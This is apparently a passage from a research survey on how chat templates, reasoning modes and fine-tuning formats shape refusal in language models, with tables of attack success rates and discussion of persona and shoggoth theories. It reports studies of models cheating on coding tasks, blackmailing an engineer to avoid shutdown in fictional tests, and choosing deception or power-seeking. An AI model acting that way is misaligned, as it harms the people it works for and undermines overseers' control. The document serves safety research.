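The researchers compared different tokens only by training probes. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes detected harm more clearly at the end-of-turn token alone, or at just the word "assistant", than at an ordinary line break. Both tokens also suggest that a new turn is beginning, so the result could be due to the particular tokens or to the fresh start. One could test this by ending the harmful reply and starting another in a plain-text layout that the model understands but never saw in safety training. If refusals returned just as strongly, the fresh start would matter more than the particular tokens.

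### Reasoning tags and the start of the answer

In reasoning models, the tag that closes the private reasoning is another boundary inside the assistant's turn. A model can consider refusing before this tag and still answer the request after it, or consider answering and then refuse.

Some of these models can switch from this thinking mode to a non-thinking mode, in which the template supplies an empty pair of reasoning tags. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) explains that in Qwen3-32B, both modes use the same weights and the empty pair is a prefill. The model then continues as though it had finished reasoning.

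Switching a model between thinking and non-thinking modes is a useful experiment because the network stays the same and only the text it reads and writes changes. But turning thinking off doesn't stop all reasoning. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B still wrote an average of 4,062 tokens per problem on a difficult mathematics test in non-thinking mode, compared with 11,394 in thinking mode. Its accuracy was 24% without thinking and 63% with it.

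*When Thinking Backfires* (September 2025), which found attention heads supporting refusal through this empty gap, also measured refusal signals along the whole string in Qwen3-4B. The model's activations distinguished harmful from harmless requests in both thinking and non-thinking modes. In non-thinking mode, they also distinguished requests the model would refuse from those it would answer, especially at the end-of-turn marker and in the empty gap. In thinking mode, the signals for refusing and answering overlapped during the reasoning.

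When the model was about to write its first token in thinking mode, one attention head attended mainly to the word "assistant" in the header. In non-thinking mode, it attended to the empty gap between the reasoning tags. The researchers interpret this as a shift away from reasoning that helps the user and towards refusal. But the head may just attend to whichever template tokens come shortly before the model starts writing, in which case the empty gap would serve the same function as the header in a model without reasoning tags.

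### Refusal with thinking on and off

The same study found that thinking made all four Qwen3 models it tested more likely to give harmful answers. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) found the same effect in three sizes of Qwen3, using 2,000 harmful requests. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested four smaller sizes and measured increases of 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points.

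Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, found almost no difference using 200 requests from SORRY-Bench and real chatbot conversations. The table compares the four studies on the two Qwen3 models that at least three of them tested. It shows the share of requests that got harmful answers or, for Li and colleagues, full compliance.

| Study | Qwen3-8B, thinking off | Qwen3-8B, thinking on | Qwen3-32B, thinking off | Qwen3-32B, thinking on |
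|---|---|---|---|---|
| *When Thinking Backfires* | 9.8% | 15.7% | 7.6% | 23.1% |
| *When Models Outthink Their Safety* | 35.4% | 41.4% | 30.9% | 41.5% |
| Latif and colleagues | 18.3% | 20.0% | not tested | not tested |
| Li and colleagues | 24.5% | 23.5% | 31.0% | 32.5% |

For the 8B model, the studies may not disagree. Latif and colleagues' increase of 1.7 points narrowly missed statistical significance, and with 200 requests Li and colleagues couldn't have reliably detected a change that small. The results for the 32B model are harder to reconcile, because an increase of 15 points should have been visible even in the smaller study. The studies used different requests and judges, and either difference could be responsible.

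Li and colleagues also tested two commercial models from 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 declined 85.5% of the requests without reasoning and 85.0% with it, while GPT-5.3 declined 87.5% without reasoning and 88.5% with it. These results suggest that reasoning doesn't have to weaken refusal, but we can't tell from them what effect an empty pair of tags has, because the companies don't publish how these models switch modes.

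The wording of refusals changed even where the refusal rate didn't. Qwen3-32B gave no reason in 18.3% of its refusals without thinking and 8.9% with it. For GPT-5.3, the share rose from 9.1% without thinking to 14.7% with it. Changes like these can cause errors when a judge identifies refusals by matching set phrases.

Looking only at the final answer can also miss part of the harm, because visible reasoning can give the user the harmful answer even if the model refuses after the closing tag. Latif and colleagues had a judge read both the reasoning and the final answer, and counted a response as unsafe if either gave real help with the harmful request. By this measure, thinking raised the unsafe rate by 5.2 to 13.4 points across the four model sizes, and the increase was clear even in the 8B model.

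### Does the reasoning decide whether to refuse?

A model might give more harmful answers because it judges harm less accurately or because it complies more readily with any request. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested this by including harmless requests that models often refuse by mistake. They generated 32 replies to each request in each mode and recorded whether most were refusals.

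Between 70% and 97% of requests had the same outcome with and without thinking, depending on the model and the type of request. With thinking, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning answered more harmful requests but refused fewer harmless ones. Thinking had the opposite effect on GPT-OSS-20B. None of the four improved on both, which suggests that thinking mostly changed how willing they were to answer rather than how well they recognized harm.

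Whether the model would refuse was often predictable before it had done any reasoning. Ri and colleagues trained a probe to predict refusal from the activation at the first reasoning token. Given one request that the model would refuse and one that it would answer, the probe scored the refused request higher 84% to 95% of the time. The token itself helped little with the prediction, so the probe relied on information from the request that was already in the activation. The signal was weak through most of the input and rose sharply near its end.

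A predictable outcome isn't necessarily one that the model has already settled, because the reasoning might reliably reach the same conclusion each time. Ri and colleagues therefore cut the reasoning off at different points and had the model write eight final answers from each. If $q$ is the share of those answers that are refusals, their measure of remaining uncertainty is

$$4q(1-q),$$

which is 1 when refusal and compliance are equally likely and 0 when the outcome is always the same. After the first fifth of the reasoning, the average was already below 0.2. For a single request, that would be roughly a 95% chance of one outcome and a 5% chance of the other. The reasoning often went on to weigh whether to help, but about 74% of these changes of direction came when the outcome was already nearly certain.

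These results seem to conflict with *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, which found that reasoning affects refusal. The choice of requests may explain the difference, because that study concentrated on requests whose outcomes varied, while Ri and colleagues included many with a predictable outcome. Both results would also follow if the first few sentences of reasoning usually determined whether the model refuses. That would resemble shallow alignment, where the opening of an ordinary reply has this effect.

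Cutting the reasoning short can make a poorly aligned model safer. Yin and colleagues traced a sudden drop in refusal signals to the tokens that close the reasoning. When they inserted those tokens early, the drop became smaller and the models refused more often. *SafeChain* (2025) found that reasoning models from DeepSeek's R1 family were safest when they did no reasoning.

Forcing the R1 models to reason for longer than usual also improved their safety, so less reasoning is not always safer. The researchers suggest that the extra text let the models reflect on where their reasoning was going. If so, where the reasoning stops matters as well as its length, because a closing tag just after a plan to comply means the model starts its answer from that plan.

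## How does the format used in later training change what a model refuses?

Companies often train a finished chat model further, for example to improve its mathematics or medical advice. This can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when every new example is harmless. If refusal depends on the chat template, harmless training in that template should weaken refusal more than the same training in another format.

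The toy model of refusal shows why this test needs care. Each harmless example rewards the model for answering, which lowers its refusal score. Part of the reduction applies to all text, and the rest only to text in the example's format. Suppose the two parts are equal, so that training on harmless examples lowers the score by 2 in their format and by 1 in any other. The table gives the resulting refusal rates for harmful requests.

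| Harmless training | Refusal partly tied to the template: tested in it | Tested outside it | Refusal a global trait: tested in the template | Tested outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 50% | 88% | 88% |
| In the template | 50% | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| Outside it | 73% | 12% | 73% | 50% |

In both cases, training outside the template does less damage to refusals inside it. The model has learned to answer in a way that is partly tied to one format, which can happen whether or not refusal depends on the template. Testing refusals outside the template after training inside it is more informative. If the training erased a link between the template and refusal, those refusals should survive.

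### Varying the training and test formats separately

In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. They then gave it 400 direct requests for help with malware, illegal drugs, phishing and disinformation. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

The plain format labels the question and the answer. The chat format puts Llama 2's instruction tokens around the question, and a third format does the same but adds a safety prompt telling the model to avoid harmful content. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), averaged over three training runs.

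| Trained in | Tested in plain format | Tested in chat format | Tested in chat format with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.75% | 2.75% | 0.00% |
| Plain format | 40.08% | 7.83% | 0.42% |
| Chat format | 34.08% | 11.00% | 1.08% |

Without the safety prompt, training did slightly more damage in the format it used than in the other one. The four increases in the first two columns are all between 1.1 and 1.6 on the log-odds scale, so most of the damage carried over to the other format, whichever one training used.

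The model's new tendency to answer was tied to the whole layout used in training, and the wording around the question could matter more than the special tokens. Lyu and colleagues also trained the model in a chat format with a longer introduction, which says that an instruction follows and asks for a suitable response. When they tested it with that introduction, the ASR rose from 4.75% to 46.42%. With the same instruction tokens but no introduction, the ASR rose from 2.75% to 8.08%.

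### Training with a safety prompt

When Lyu and colleagues trained the model with the safety prompt, it became less safe with the prompt than without it. Training raised its attack success rate (ASR) with the prompt from 0% to 18.08%, while its ASR without the prompt was 6.83%. When they trained the model without the prompt and added it only for testing, the ASR was 1.08%. The model solved 30.0% of the mathematics problems this way, compared with 33.5% when they used the prompt in both training and testing.

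They therefore advise developers to train without a safety prompt and deploy with one. Stopping training early worked less well because the model also learned less mathematics.

On a conference poster about the work, Lyu and colleagues suggest that training can "overload" a model's behavior in the format used for training. The model would learn to respond to that format, including any safety prompt in it, by answering a problem. A safety prompt that was absent from the training would still work as an instruction. They offer this as a guess and say their understanding of the effect is quite limited.

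The advice also helped with two other models, although neither became as safe as it was originally. These figures are for the same 400 requests, and every test included the safety prompt.

| Model | No further training | Trained with the safety prompt | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.00% | 18.08% | 1.08% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.75% | 27.00% | 4.50% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 4.50% | 48.00% | 19.00% |

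A more obvious remedy is to mix refusals into the new training data. Lyu and colleagues added about 2,500 harmful requests with safe replies, and Llama's ASR in the chat format without a safety prompt fell from 11% to 0.25%. But those requests resembled the ones in the test. The researchers also wrote 100 questions that begin like a mathematics problem and end with a request for a social media post encouraging dangerous behavior. The original model gave harmful answers to 4% of them, the mathematics-trained model to 22%, and the model trained on mathematics and refusals to 14%. Adding the safety prompt at test time reduced that 14% to 4%. The test is narrow because all 100 questions end with much the same request, but it shows that a model trained on a few thousand refusals can still give harmful answers to a new kind of question.

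Developers can also use this dependence on format as a safeguard. *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (2024) ties refusal to a secret prefix that the model's operator adds to every request.

### Distilling harmless answers

Budathoki and colleagues asked the same question about distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Half of the training loss was for predicting reference answers, and half was the KL divergence between the teacher's and student's predictions. The students were the three small models they also tested without templates, and the training data was about 11,400 harmless instructions with answers.

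All three student models became less safe when prompted with their chat templates if the training had used those templates, but the loss of safety was usually much smaller if it had used the plain format. Gemma's attack success rate (ASR) on SORRY-Bench rose by 35.32 percentage points after chat-format training and by 3.14 after plain-format training. Qwen's ASR on HarmBench rose by 13.12 points after chat-format training and by 0.12 after plain-format training.

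The effect also occurs without distillation. Training the larger Gemma-2-9B on the examples alone raised its attack success rate on SORRY-Bench from 12.05% to 46.36% with the chat template, but only to 12.58% with the plain format.

The refusal direction also changed more after chat-format training. The researchers compared the direction before training, $r$, with the direction afterwards, $r'$, using cosine similarity:

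$$\cos(r, r') = \frac{r \cdot r'}{\lVert r \rVert\, \lVert r' \rVert}.$$

A similarity of 1 means that the two directions are the same, and 0 means that they are at right angles. For Gemma, the similarity was 0.53 (an angle of about 58 degrees) after chat-format training and 0.99 after plain training. Qwen's results were almost identical to Gemma's, while Llama's were 0.75 and 0.97.

The researchers measured these directions only in the chat template, so plain training might have changed the direction more in the plain format. They also used harmless prompts from the same collection as the training data, so some of the rotation could come from the model learning to handle those prompts, without any change in how it represents harmful ones.

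The rotated direction still contributed to refusal. When Budathoki and colleagues removed it from the chat-trained Gemma, the attack success rate on 40 harmful prompts rose from 25% to 62.5%.

### Did plain training do less harm because it taught less?

Plain training may do less damage to refusals in the chat template because few of its effects carry over to the template. Budathoki and colleagues also measured how closely the students' replies matched reference answers to ordinary instructions. Gemma's score in the chat template rose by 7.83 points after chat-format training but only 1.28 points after plain training. Plain training therefore produced 16% of the benefit of chat-format training and 9% of its harm on SORRY-Bench.

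The researchers argue against this explanation by pointing to Llama. Plain training raised its attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench from 12.18% to 29.81%, even though it improved Llama's usefulness less than training with the chat template did. But that increase looks like an outlier, because when they repeated plain training with two other distillation losses, the ASR was 12.56% and 12.50%, close to its value before training.

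Mixing the two formats gave a better balance between usefulness and safety. With half of the examples in each format, Gemma got 91% of the extra usefulness that chat-format training had over plain training, but only 61% of the extra harm on SORRY-Bench. For Llama, the figures were 90% and 23%. If plain training were just a weaker version of chat-format training, harm and usefulness would probably have risen more closely together. Still, mixing left Gemma much less safe than before any distillation, raising its ASR from 16.04% to 38.94%.

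In another experiment, the researchers gave the teacher and the student different formats. The table shows the change in ASR, in percentage points, when they tested the student in its chat template.

| Student's format in training | Teacher's format | Gemma on SORRY-Bench | Llama on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | +3.14 | +17.63 |
| Plain | Chat | +0.86 | −0.74 |
| Chat | Plain | +2.29 | +1.26 |
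| Chat | Chat | +35.32 | +27.57 |

Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's format is the main cause of the damage. But using the template for the student alone did very little harm, which suggests a combined effect. Even then, half of the student's training loss came from reference answers in the template, so harmless training in the template isn't always enough to weaken refusal.

A teacher using a different format may have limited how much the student changed. This would fit the result for Gemma-2-9B, which lost much of its refusal in the template without any teacher. The researchers report only safety scores for the mismatched students, so we can't tell whether they also learned less from the training.

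### Testing the trained models in both formats

The most informative results come from testing each trained student in both formats. The table shows the percentage-point change in ASR relative to the same model before distillation.

| Model and training format | SORRY-Bench, tested in template | SORRY-Bench, tested in plain format | HarmBench, tested in template | HarmBench, tested in plain format |
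|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, chat | +4.14 | +19.24 | +27.57 | +7.12 |
| Llama, plain | +0.64 | +15.46 | +17.63 | −2.13 |
| Gemma, chat | +35.32 | +51.59 | +8.00 | +9.81 |
| Gemma, plain | +3.14 | +21.07 | +2.69 | +17.06 |
| Qwen, chat | +4.70 | +9.17 | +13.12 | +4.62 |
| Qwen, plain | −1.36 | +12.73 | +0.12 | +4.50 |

After training in the plain format, models refused SORRY-Bench requests about as often as before when tested with the template, but much less often when tested in the plain format. A developer who tested only with the template would conclude that the training had been nearly harmless. Gemma and Qwen show the same pattern on HarmBench. Llama instead gave more harmful responses with the template and slightly fewer in the plain format, although repeated runs make the increase with the template doubtful.

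Chat-format training raised the attack success rate (ASR) in both formats on both benchmarks. On SORRY-Bench, the increase was larger in the plain format than in the template for all three models, even on the log-odds scale. After this training, Gemma gave harmful answers to 71.51% of the requests in the plain format.

Budathoki and colleagues suggest that repeated training on harmless conversations overwrites a link between the role tokens and refusal. That could explain the loss of refusals inside the template, but refusals were also lost in the plain format, which has no role tokens and so should have been mostly unaffected. This suggests that refusal in both formats depends partly on something they share, which training in the template can weaken.

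Refusal in these models therefore seems to depend only partly on the chat template. Without the template, refusal is weaker to begin with, and training in either format can weaken it further. Some of the increase in compliance in the plain format may also reflect better comprehension, if the models had been rambling in reply to plain requests and the training taught them to answer.

### Safety data from before the template

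Training on harmless examples tests how easily refusal breaks. Developers can also try to make safe behavior broader, much as training a model to recover from a harmful opening makes refusal depend less on how a reply starts. They could start with pretraining, because a trait that a base model learns before it has seen a chat template can't initially depend on one.

*Safety Pretraining* made a base model less likely to complete harmful text. The researchers rewrote harmful web pages to explain their dangers and turned the worst ones into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request. They often replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or occupations, such as student and teacher, so the training data included refusals from many kinds of speaker. They also turned the dialogues into articles with moral lessons.

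This material made later safety training more durable. After the same post-training, all versions of the 1.7-billion-parameter model refused nearly every harmful request. The researchers then trained them on GSM8K and tested them again.

| Pretraining data | ASR after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safe text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
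| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0% |

Leaving harmful text out of the training data made the model slightly less safe, perhaps because it had never learned to recognize such material. Adding a warning tag to harmful passages, and steering the model away from text where it predicted the tag, lowered the attack success rate to about 8%. Adding the tag only in post-training left the rate at about 30%. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the varied speaker names, so we don't know how much they contributed.

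In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when this safety data entered pretraining. With ordinary sampling, the safest base models were trained on only safe text for the first 20% or 60% of pretraining. Those trained on only safe text throughout were the least safe. After mathematics training, the model that began receiving the safety data at the 20% point did best. Starting later means less safety data in total, so more data alone can't explain the benefit.

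In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied the choices an AI makes when it could deceive people, gain power or avoid being shut down. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters and added documents that describe AIs behaving well in such situations. These documents made up about 1% of the data. They then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between a good action and a bad one.

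The ordinary base model chose the bad action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had read the extra documents. On topics that the documents didn't cover, the rates were 40% and 6%. After both models had identical post-training, the rates were 34% and 9% with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior.

The added documents seem to have had a larger effect than the post-training, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the safety examples in post-training mostly concerned toxic language and dangerous requests, not deception or resistance to shutdown. Choosing between two written options is also much easier than behaving well over a long task. The documents didn't stop models from becoming broadly misaligned when the researchers later trained them on narrowly harmful data.

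Both projects show that a base model can behave more safely without a template. But post-training could make some of that behavior depend on the template, and tests of the base model can't detect this. Detecting it would require comparing the finished chat models on the same requests with and without their templates.

### Safety training in varied formats

The limits of chat-only safety training have become a practical problem because models now act as agents, using tools to carry out tasks. In November 2025, Anthropic tested this kind of training on a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Safety training on chat-style prompts made the model behave well in conversation but not in programming work, The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reported.

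*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes a similar gap in Anthropic's own models. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of their harmlessness training had consisted of conversations without tools. The researchers think this was largely why the blackmail occurred, and that the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in dramatic stories.

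To test whether more variety would help, researchers took harmful requests from the existing training data and kept the user's words unchanged, but added tool descriptions and made the system prompts more varied and complex. The tools were never useful for the request, and a person was always present in the conversation. Reinforcement learning on a mixture that included these versions still improved behavior in the agent tests faster than training on the simple conversations alone. The effect was small but significant.

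Tool descriptions normally appear inside a chat template, so this experiment changed the template's contents but did not remove it. The results support the idea that safety training carries over better when the training setting varies, but they don't show how the models would behave without a template.

Training on ordinary documents also helped. The researchers trained a base model on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and on stories about well-behaved AIs, then gave it some general chat training. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of document training lasted through later reinforcement learning. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that such documents can also change what a model learns from later examples. Two models that were first trained on different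 descriptions of how they should behave adopted different values after identical alignment training.

However, a change of format isn't always necessary. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the agent tests and showed the assistant resisting the temptation to misbehave. Its misalignment rate fell only from 22% to 15%, but it fell to about 3% when the replies also explained the assistant's ethical reasons.

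They then got about the same improvement from a much smaller set of ordinary conversations, without tools, in which the user rather than the AI faced an ethical dilemma and asked for advice. The reasons in the replies seem to have carried over to agent tasks better than simple demonstrations did, even though the demonstrations looked far more like the test.

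## Is alignment a property of the network, of a character, or of the format?

Researchers can make a model refuse in more settings or in fewer, but they disagree about whether this changes the network, a character the network writes, or the network's response to a familiar layout. These options overlap more than they seem to, because refusal is a disposition, like the fragility of a glass. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), philosophers usually describe a disposition by its stimulus conditions, such as being struck, and its manifestation, such as shattering. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. Character traits work in much the same way. David Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* gives the example of an irascible man, who would become angry if provoked.

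A model that refuses harmful requests only inside its chat template still has a disposition to refuse, and that disposition is a property of the network, just as a glass is fragile even when nothing strikes it. People can reasonably dispute how broad the triggering conditions are and which features of the text they involve.

On the simplest definition, a thing has a disposition if it would give a particular response whenever it met a particular stimulus. Lewis rejects this definition, and the standard counterexamples to it resemble ways a refusal test can mislead.

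| Counterexample | Why the definition fails | A similar case with a chat model |
|---|---|---|
| A fragile glass wrapped in packing material | The glass is fragile, but the packing "masks" this by preventing it from breaking | The model would normally refuse, but a prefill has already begun a helpful answer |
| A sturdy foam dish whose owner tears it apart on hearing it struck | The dish breaks when struck without being fragile | A separate filter replaces the model's harmful answer with a refusal |
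| A dead wire attached to a device that makes it live just before anything touches it | The wire gains the disposition only because of the test | A service switches to a more cautious model when a request looks harmful |

A masked disposition can look the same from outside as one with narrow triggering conditions. If a model stops refusing when the template is missing, we could say that it is disposed to refuse only inside the template, or that it is disposed to refuse everywhere but the strange format prevents it from doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Lewis treated the packed glass as a choice between two such descriptions.

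Researchers can look inside a network for evidence of whether refusal is masked or has narrow triggering conditions. "Masked" is a better description if the network still represents the request as harmful and begins to move towards a refusal, but something later stops it. If that process never starts, the triggering conditions are narrow. Zhao and colleagues found that some models still represented a request as harmful while complying with it, which fits masking, but they studied disguised requests rather than missing templates.

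### Is safety "in the formatting"?

Refusals can weaken without the chat template, but the template alone didn't produce a safe assistant in a network whose weights hadn't been trained on it. The base version of Gemma 2 9B rarely responded sensibly when prompted in Gemma's chat template.

The toy model of refusal shows why a refusal rate can't be divided into a share from the format and a share from the weights. With equally strong features, the markers add nothing to the model's refusal rate before training. After training they add 38 points (88% inside the template, 50% outside), so their whole effect comes from what training did to the weights.

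Labels made of ordinary words are different because a base model has already learned what they mean. Two sentences about a polite AI assistant made Pythia 12B refuse every harmful request. Formatting can therefore change how a network behaves without post-training, but only by using associations that pretraining stored in the weights.

The slogan does fit the situation of someone using a finished model, who can't change the weights and can only change the text the network reads. But two identical copies of the network, one run with the template and one without, still have the same dispositions, and swapping their inputs would swap their behavior.

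### The character view

On the character view, training shapes the Assistant, and the network only plays it. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) traces this idea to a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus and a 2023 paper by Shanahan and colleagues. Both works describe a language model as a simulator that can produce a huge variety of characters. In a separate paper, Shanahan considers systems that play a distribution of characters at once rather than one fixed character. On this account, a chat template is one of many clues that narrow the distribution.

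The early version treats the characters as short-lived, so it gives little reason to expect stable values from any of them. In newer versions, by the blogger nostalgebraist in 2025 and by Marks and colleagues in 2026, post-training makes the Assistant the default character, and its traits largely explain how the product behaves.

Marks and colleagues call their version the persona selection model. They suggest asking of any training example what sort of character would give reply $y$ to prompt $x$. Training then makes the Assistant more like that character. In its strictest form, this is Bayes' rule applied to characters:

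$$P(h \mid x, y) = \frac{P(y \mid x, h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(y \mid x, h')\,P(h')},$$

where $h$ is a hypothesis about who the Assistant is.

In an invented example, the network starts with a 99% probability that the Assistant is careful and a 1% probability that it is a saboteur. A careful assistant would put an unrequested security flaw into a program 1% of the time, and a saboteur 50% of the time. A single training example with such a flaw raises the saboteur's probability to about 34%. But if the user had asked for flawed code to use in a class, both characters would probably have written it, and the saboteur's probability would stay near 1%. Under the theory, this is why training on insecure code can make a model hostile in general, and why changing the prompts can prevent it.

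The theory predicts that a trait will appear whenever the text makes clear that the Assistant is speaking, with or without the template. Marks and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Berglund and colleagues that fits this prediction. The researchers trained a model on many statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but on no examples of Pangolin doing so, in a chat format or otherwise. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, so the training had attached the trait to the name.

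Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee this, because the result depends on which hypotheses are available to the network. "The Assistant refuses dangerous requests" and "the Assistant refuses dangerous requests in this layout" fit ordinary chat data equally well. Marks and colleagues also consider the strict Bayesian version somewhat too strong, because post-training seems to create some new features.

### From operating system to shoggoth

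Even if the Assistant is a character, something else in the network might influence what it does. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the network is like an operating system that runs characters and has no goals of its own. At the other end, the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant only because this serves them. This second possibility is called the "shoggoth", after a monster from horror fiction that wears a friendly mask in a popular meme.

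The "router" view falls between these views. Post-training might teach the network a simple mechanism for choosing which character to play, and that mechanism could serve a goal none of the characters has. In one of their examples, a network can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to play an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system deceives the user even though neither character is lying.

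A network could learn to refuse in the same way, by switching to a more cautious character when a request looks dangerous. The switch might depend on the template even if the cautious character would behave well in any format.

The table gives what each view would lead one to expect when a model continues plain text.

| View | An ordinary document | A dangerous document |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system, strict version | It continues much as a base model would | It continues much as a base model would |
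| Operating system with a content filter | It continues much as a base model would | It avoids the dangerous content |
| Router | Its choice of character may be unreliable, because it learned to choose in conversations | It avoids the content only if the switch also works outside conversations |
| Shoggoth | The network's goals may influence the text | The result depends on those goals |

Claude continued the request for a poem with notebook-like text, which fits most of these views. Marks and colleagues count this as evidence against strong versions of the shoggoth view, because they usually see no more sign of coherent goals outside conversations than they see in a base model. The evidence is fairly weak, since a network has little opportunity to pursue a goal in a few lines of notebook settings. Claude also avoided the dangerous document, which is harder to reconcile with the strict operating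 system view unless its base model would have avoided the content too.

Researchers who expect the Assistant character to account for most of a model's behavior give two reasons. First, post-training may mainly draw out abilities the base model already has. Second, the network can already write characters with goals, so adapting one of them is probably easier than learning to pursue goals from scratch. They compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers.

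Both reasons could weaken as developers do more reinforcement learning. Some readers of the essay argued that this training may erase the distinction between the network and the Assistant. The result might still develop from the Assistant but no longer resemble any character in the pretraining text. It would then be harder to predict what the model does, with or without the chat template, from how people and fictional AIs behave.

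Another objection is that the theory can explain almost any result after the fact. If training on insecure code had left models friendly, the theory could have explained that too, since most programmers who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious. A defender can answer that the flaws in that training data often look deliberate, and that for some other results, the opposite outcome would have been harder to explain. For example, models trained to use archaic bird names also began to give 38 as the number of US states, as if they were writing in the 19th century.

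The objection is stronger for behavior outside the template, because the theory can accommodate either result. If a plain-text continuation looks like a base model's, its proponents can say that the Assistant isn't speaking, and if it looks like the Assistant's, they can say that some of the character has carried over into other text. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that such observations give little evidence for choosing between the views. Predictions made before the experiment would be much more useful.

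### Preferences that might belong to the whole network

On the network view, post-training changes the network's own preferences, so the change should appear in every character it plays. This would be reassuring if those preferences were good, because changing the format or role could not easily remove them.

Some evidence from inside models counts against this view. Beckmann and Butlin describe a 2026 study by Gilg and colleagues, who found a direction in a model's activations that tracks its preference for a task. When the model wrote as the Assistant, activity along this direction was high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email. When the model had an "evil" character, the same direction became active for phishing. The direction therefore seems to represent the current character's preferences, not a fixed preference of the network.

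But this is only one direction, and other preferences elsewhere in the network could stay the same. The finding also doesn't mean that all role-play changes a model's values. According to Beckmann and Butlin, an assistant playing the villain Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, but a model that researchers have pushed more deeply into the character does not. They therefore distinguish a superficial role from the persona underneath it, which has its own stable values.

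This makes the network view hard to test with role-play alone. If a model still refuses requests while playing a pirate, the network may have a general preference for refusing, or the Assistant character may still be active during the role-play. A better test would move the model far from the Assistant, confirm this from its activations, and then check which trained behaviors remain.

### Refusal as a shortcut

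Leong and colleagues interpret the model's use of the assistant header as a shortcut. They think safety training leaves the model relying too heavily on information it gathers at the header to judge whether a request is harmful.

In machine learning, a "shortcut" usually means a misleading clue that happens to predict the right answer, such as snow in the background of most photographs of wolves. The chat template can't be that kind of clue because it surrounds both harmless and harmful requests, so a model that refused whenever it saw the template would refuse everything. The header can help the model refuse the right requests only by carrying information from the request itself.

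The shortcut view therefore has two versions. The weaker version is that the network usually reads this information from the header but could get it elsewhere, and patching experiments support this. The stronger version is that the model refuses only when the familiar layout is present. That doesn't fit the small models in Budathoki and colleagues' tests, which gave harmful answers to only a minority of bare HarmBench requests, although some of the other replies may have been rambling rather than refusals.

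The character and shortcut views make different predictions about a conversation in an unfamiliar layout, such as a plain-text play in which someone asks a character called "the AI assistant", clearly a careful modern chatbot, for something dangerous. On the character view, the assistant should refuse about as often as it does in the usual chat format, while on the stronger shortcut view it should refuse much less often, even if it answers ordinary questions well. The test should also give the play to a base model for comparison, since a base model may also know how a careful chatbot behaves.

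### Three explanations of carry-over

Marks and colleagues' coin-flip experiment and the dangerous document both suggest that some of the Assistant's preferences affect text outside its turn. Marks and colleagues offer three explanations:

- The network may have acquired preferences of its own that match the Assistant's.
- It may have learned to write stories in which events go the way the Assistant would like.
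- The Assistant's traits may "leak" into other speakers or other kinds of text.

Nobody in the conversation controls the coin. A user who shared the Assistant's tastes might choose the dice problem over the poisoning program, but couldn't make the coin land on heads. So unless the user is lying about the coin, leakage of the Assistant's tastes into the user's character explains the result less well than the other two possibilities. Varying who makes the decision and whom it affects would help to distinguish the three explanations.

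| Test | The network has the preferences | Stories favor the Assistant | Traits leak into other characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coin decides what the Assistant must do | Bias | Bias | Little bias |
| A coin in a novel decides something that involves no AI | Bias | Little bias | Little bias |
| A person in the novel freely chooses between two tasks | Bias | Little bias | Bias |

"Bias" here means that the chat model favors the Assistant's preferred outcome more than its base model does. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 covers only the first row. Leakage would be much harder to distinguish from preferences of the whole network if it can affect narration as well as characters.

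Researchers could then change the Assistant's preferences, for example by writing in the system prompt that it hates probability problems. If the coin then favored other tasks, the bias would depend on the character. If the bias stayed the same even though the model really had adopted the new character, it would be more likely that the network has preferences of its own.

A small experiment by Beckmann and Butlin gives some evidence against constant leakage. They followed Qwen 3 32B along the Assistant Axis during a conversation that gradually led it to describe itself as conscious. In one version, they kept the model close to the Assistant whenever it was writing. This barely changed its activations while it read the user's messages. The network seems to use the axis to represent the user during the user's turns, regardless of the character it plays in its own. But the model only read the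 user's words in this experiment, whereas it wrote them in the coin-flip experiment.

### What is a user talking to?

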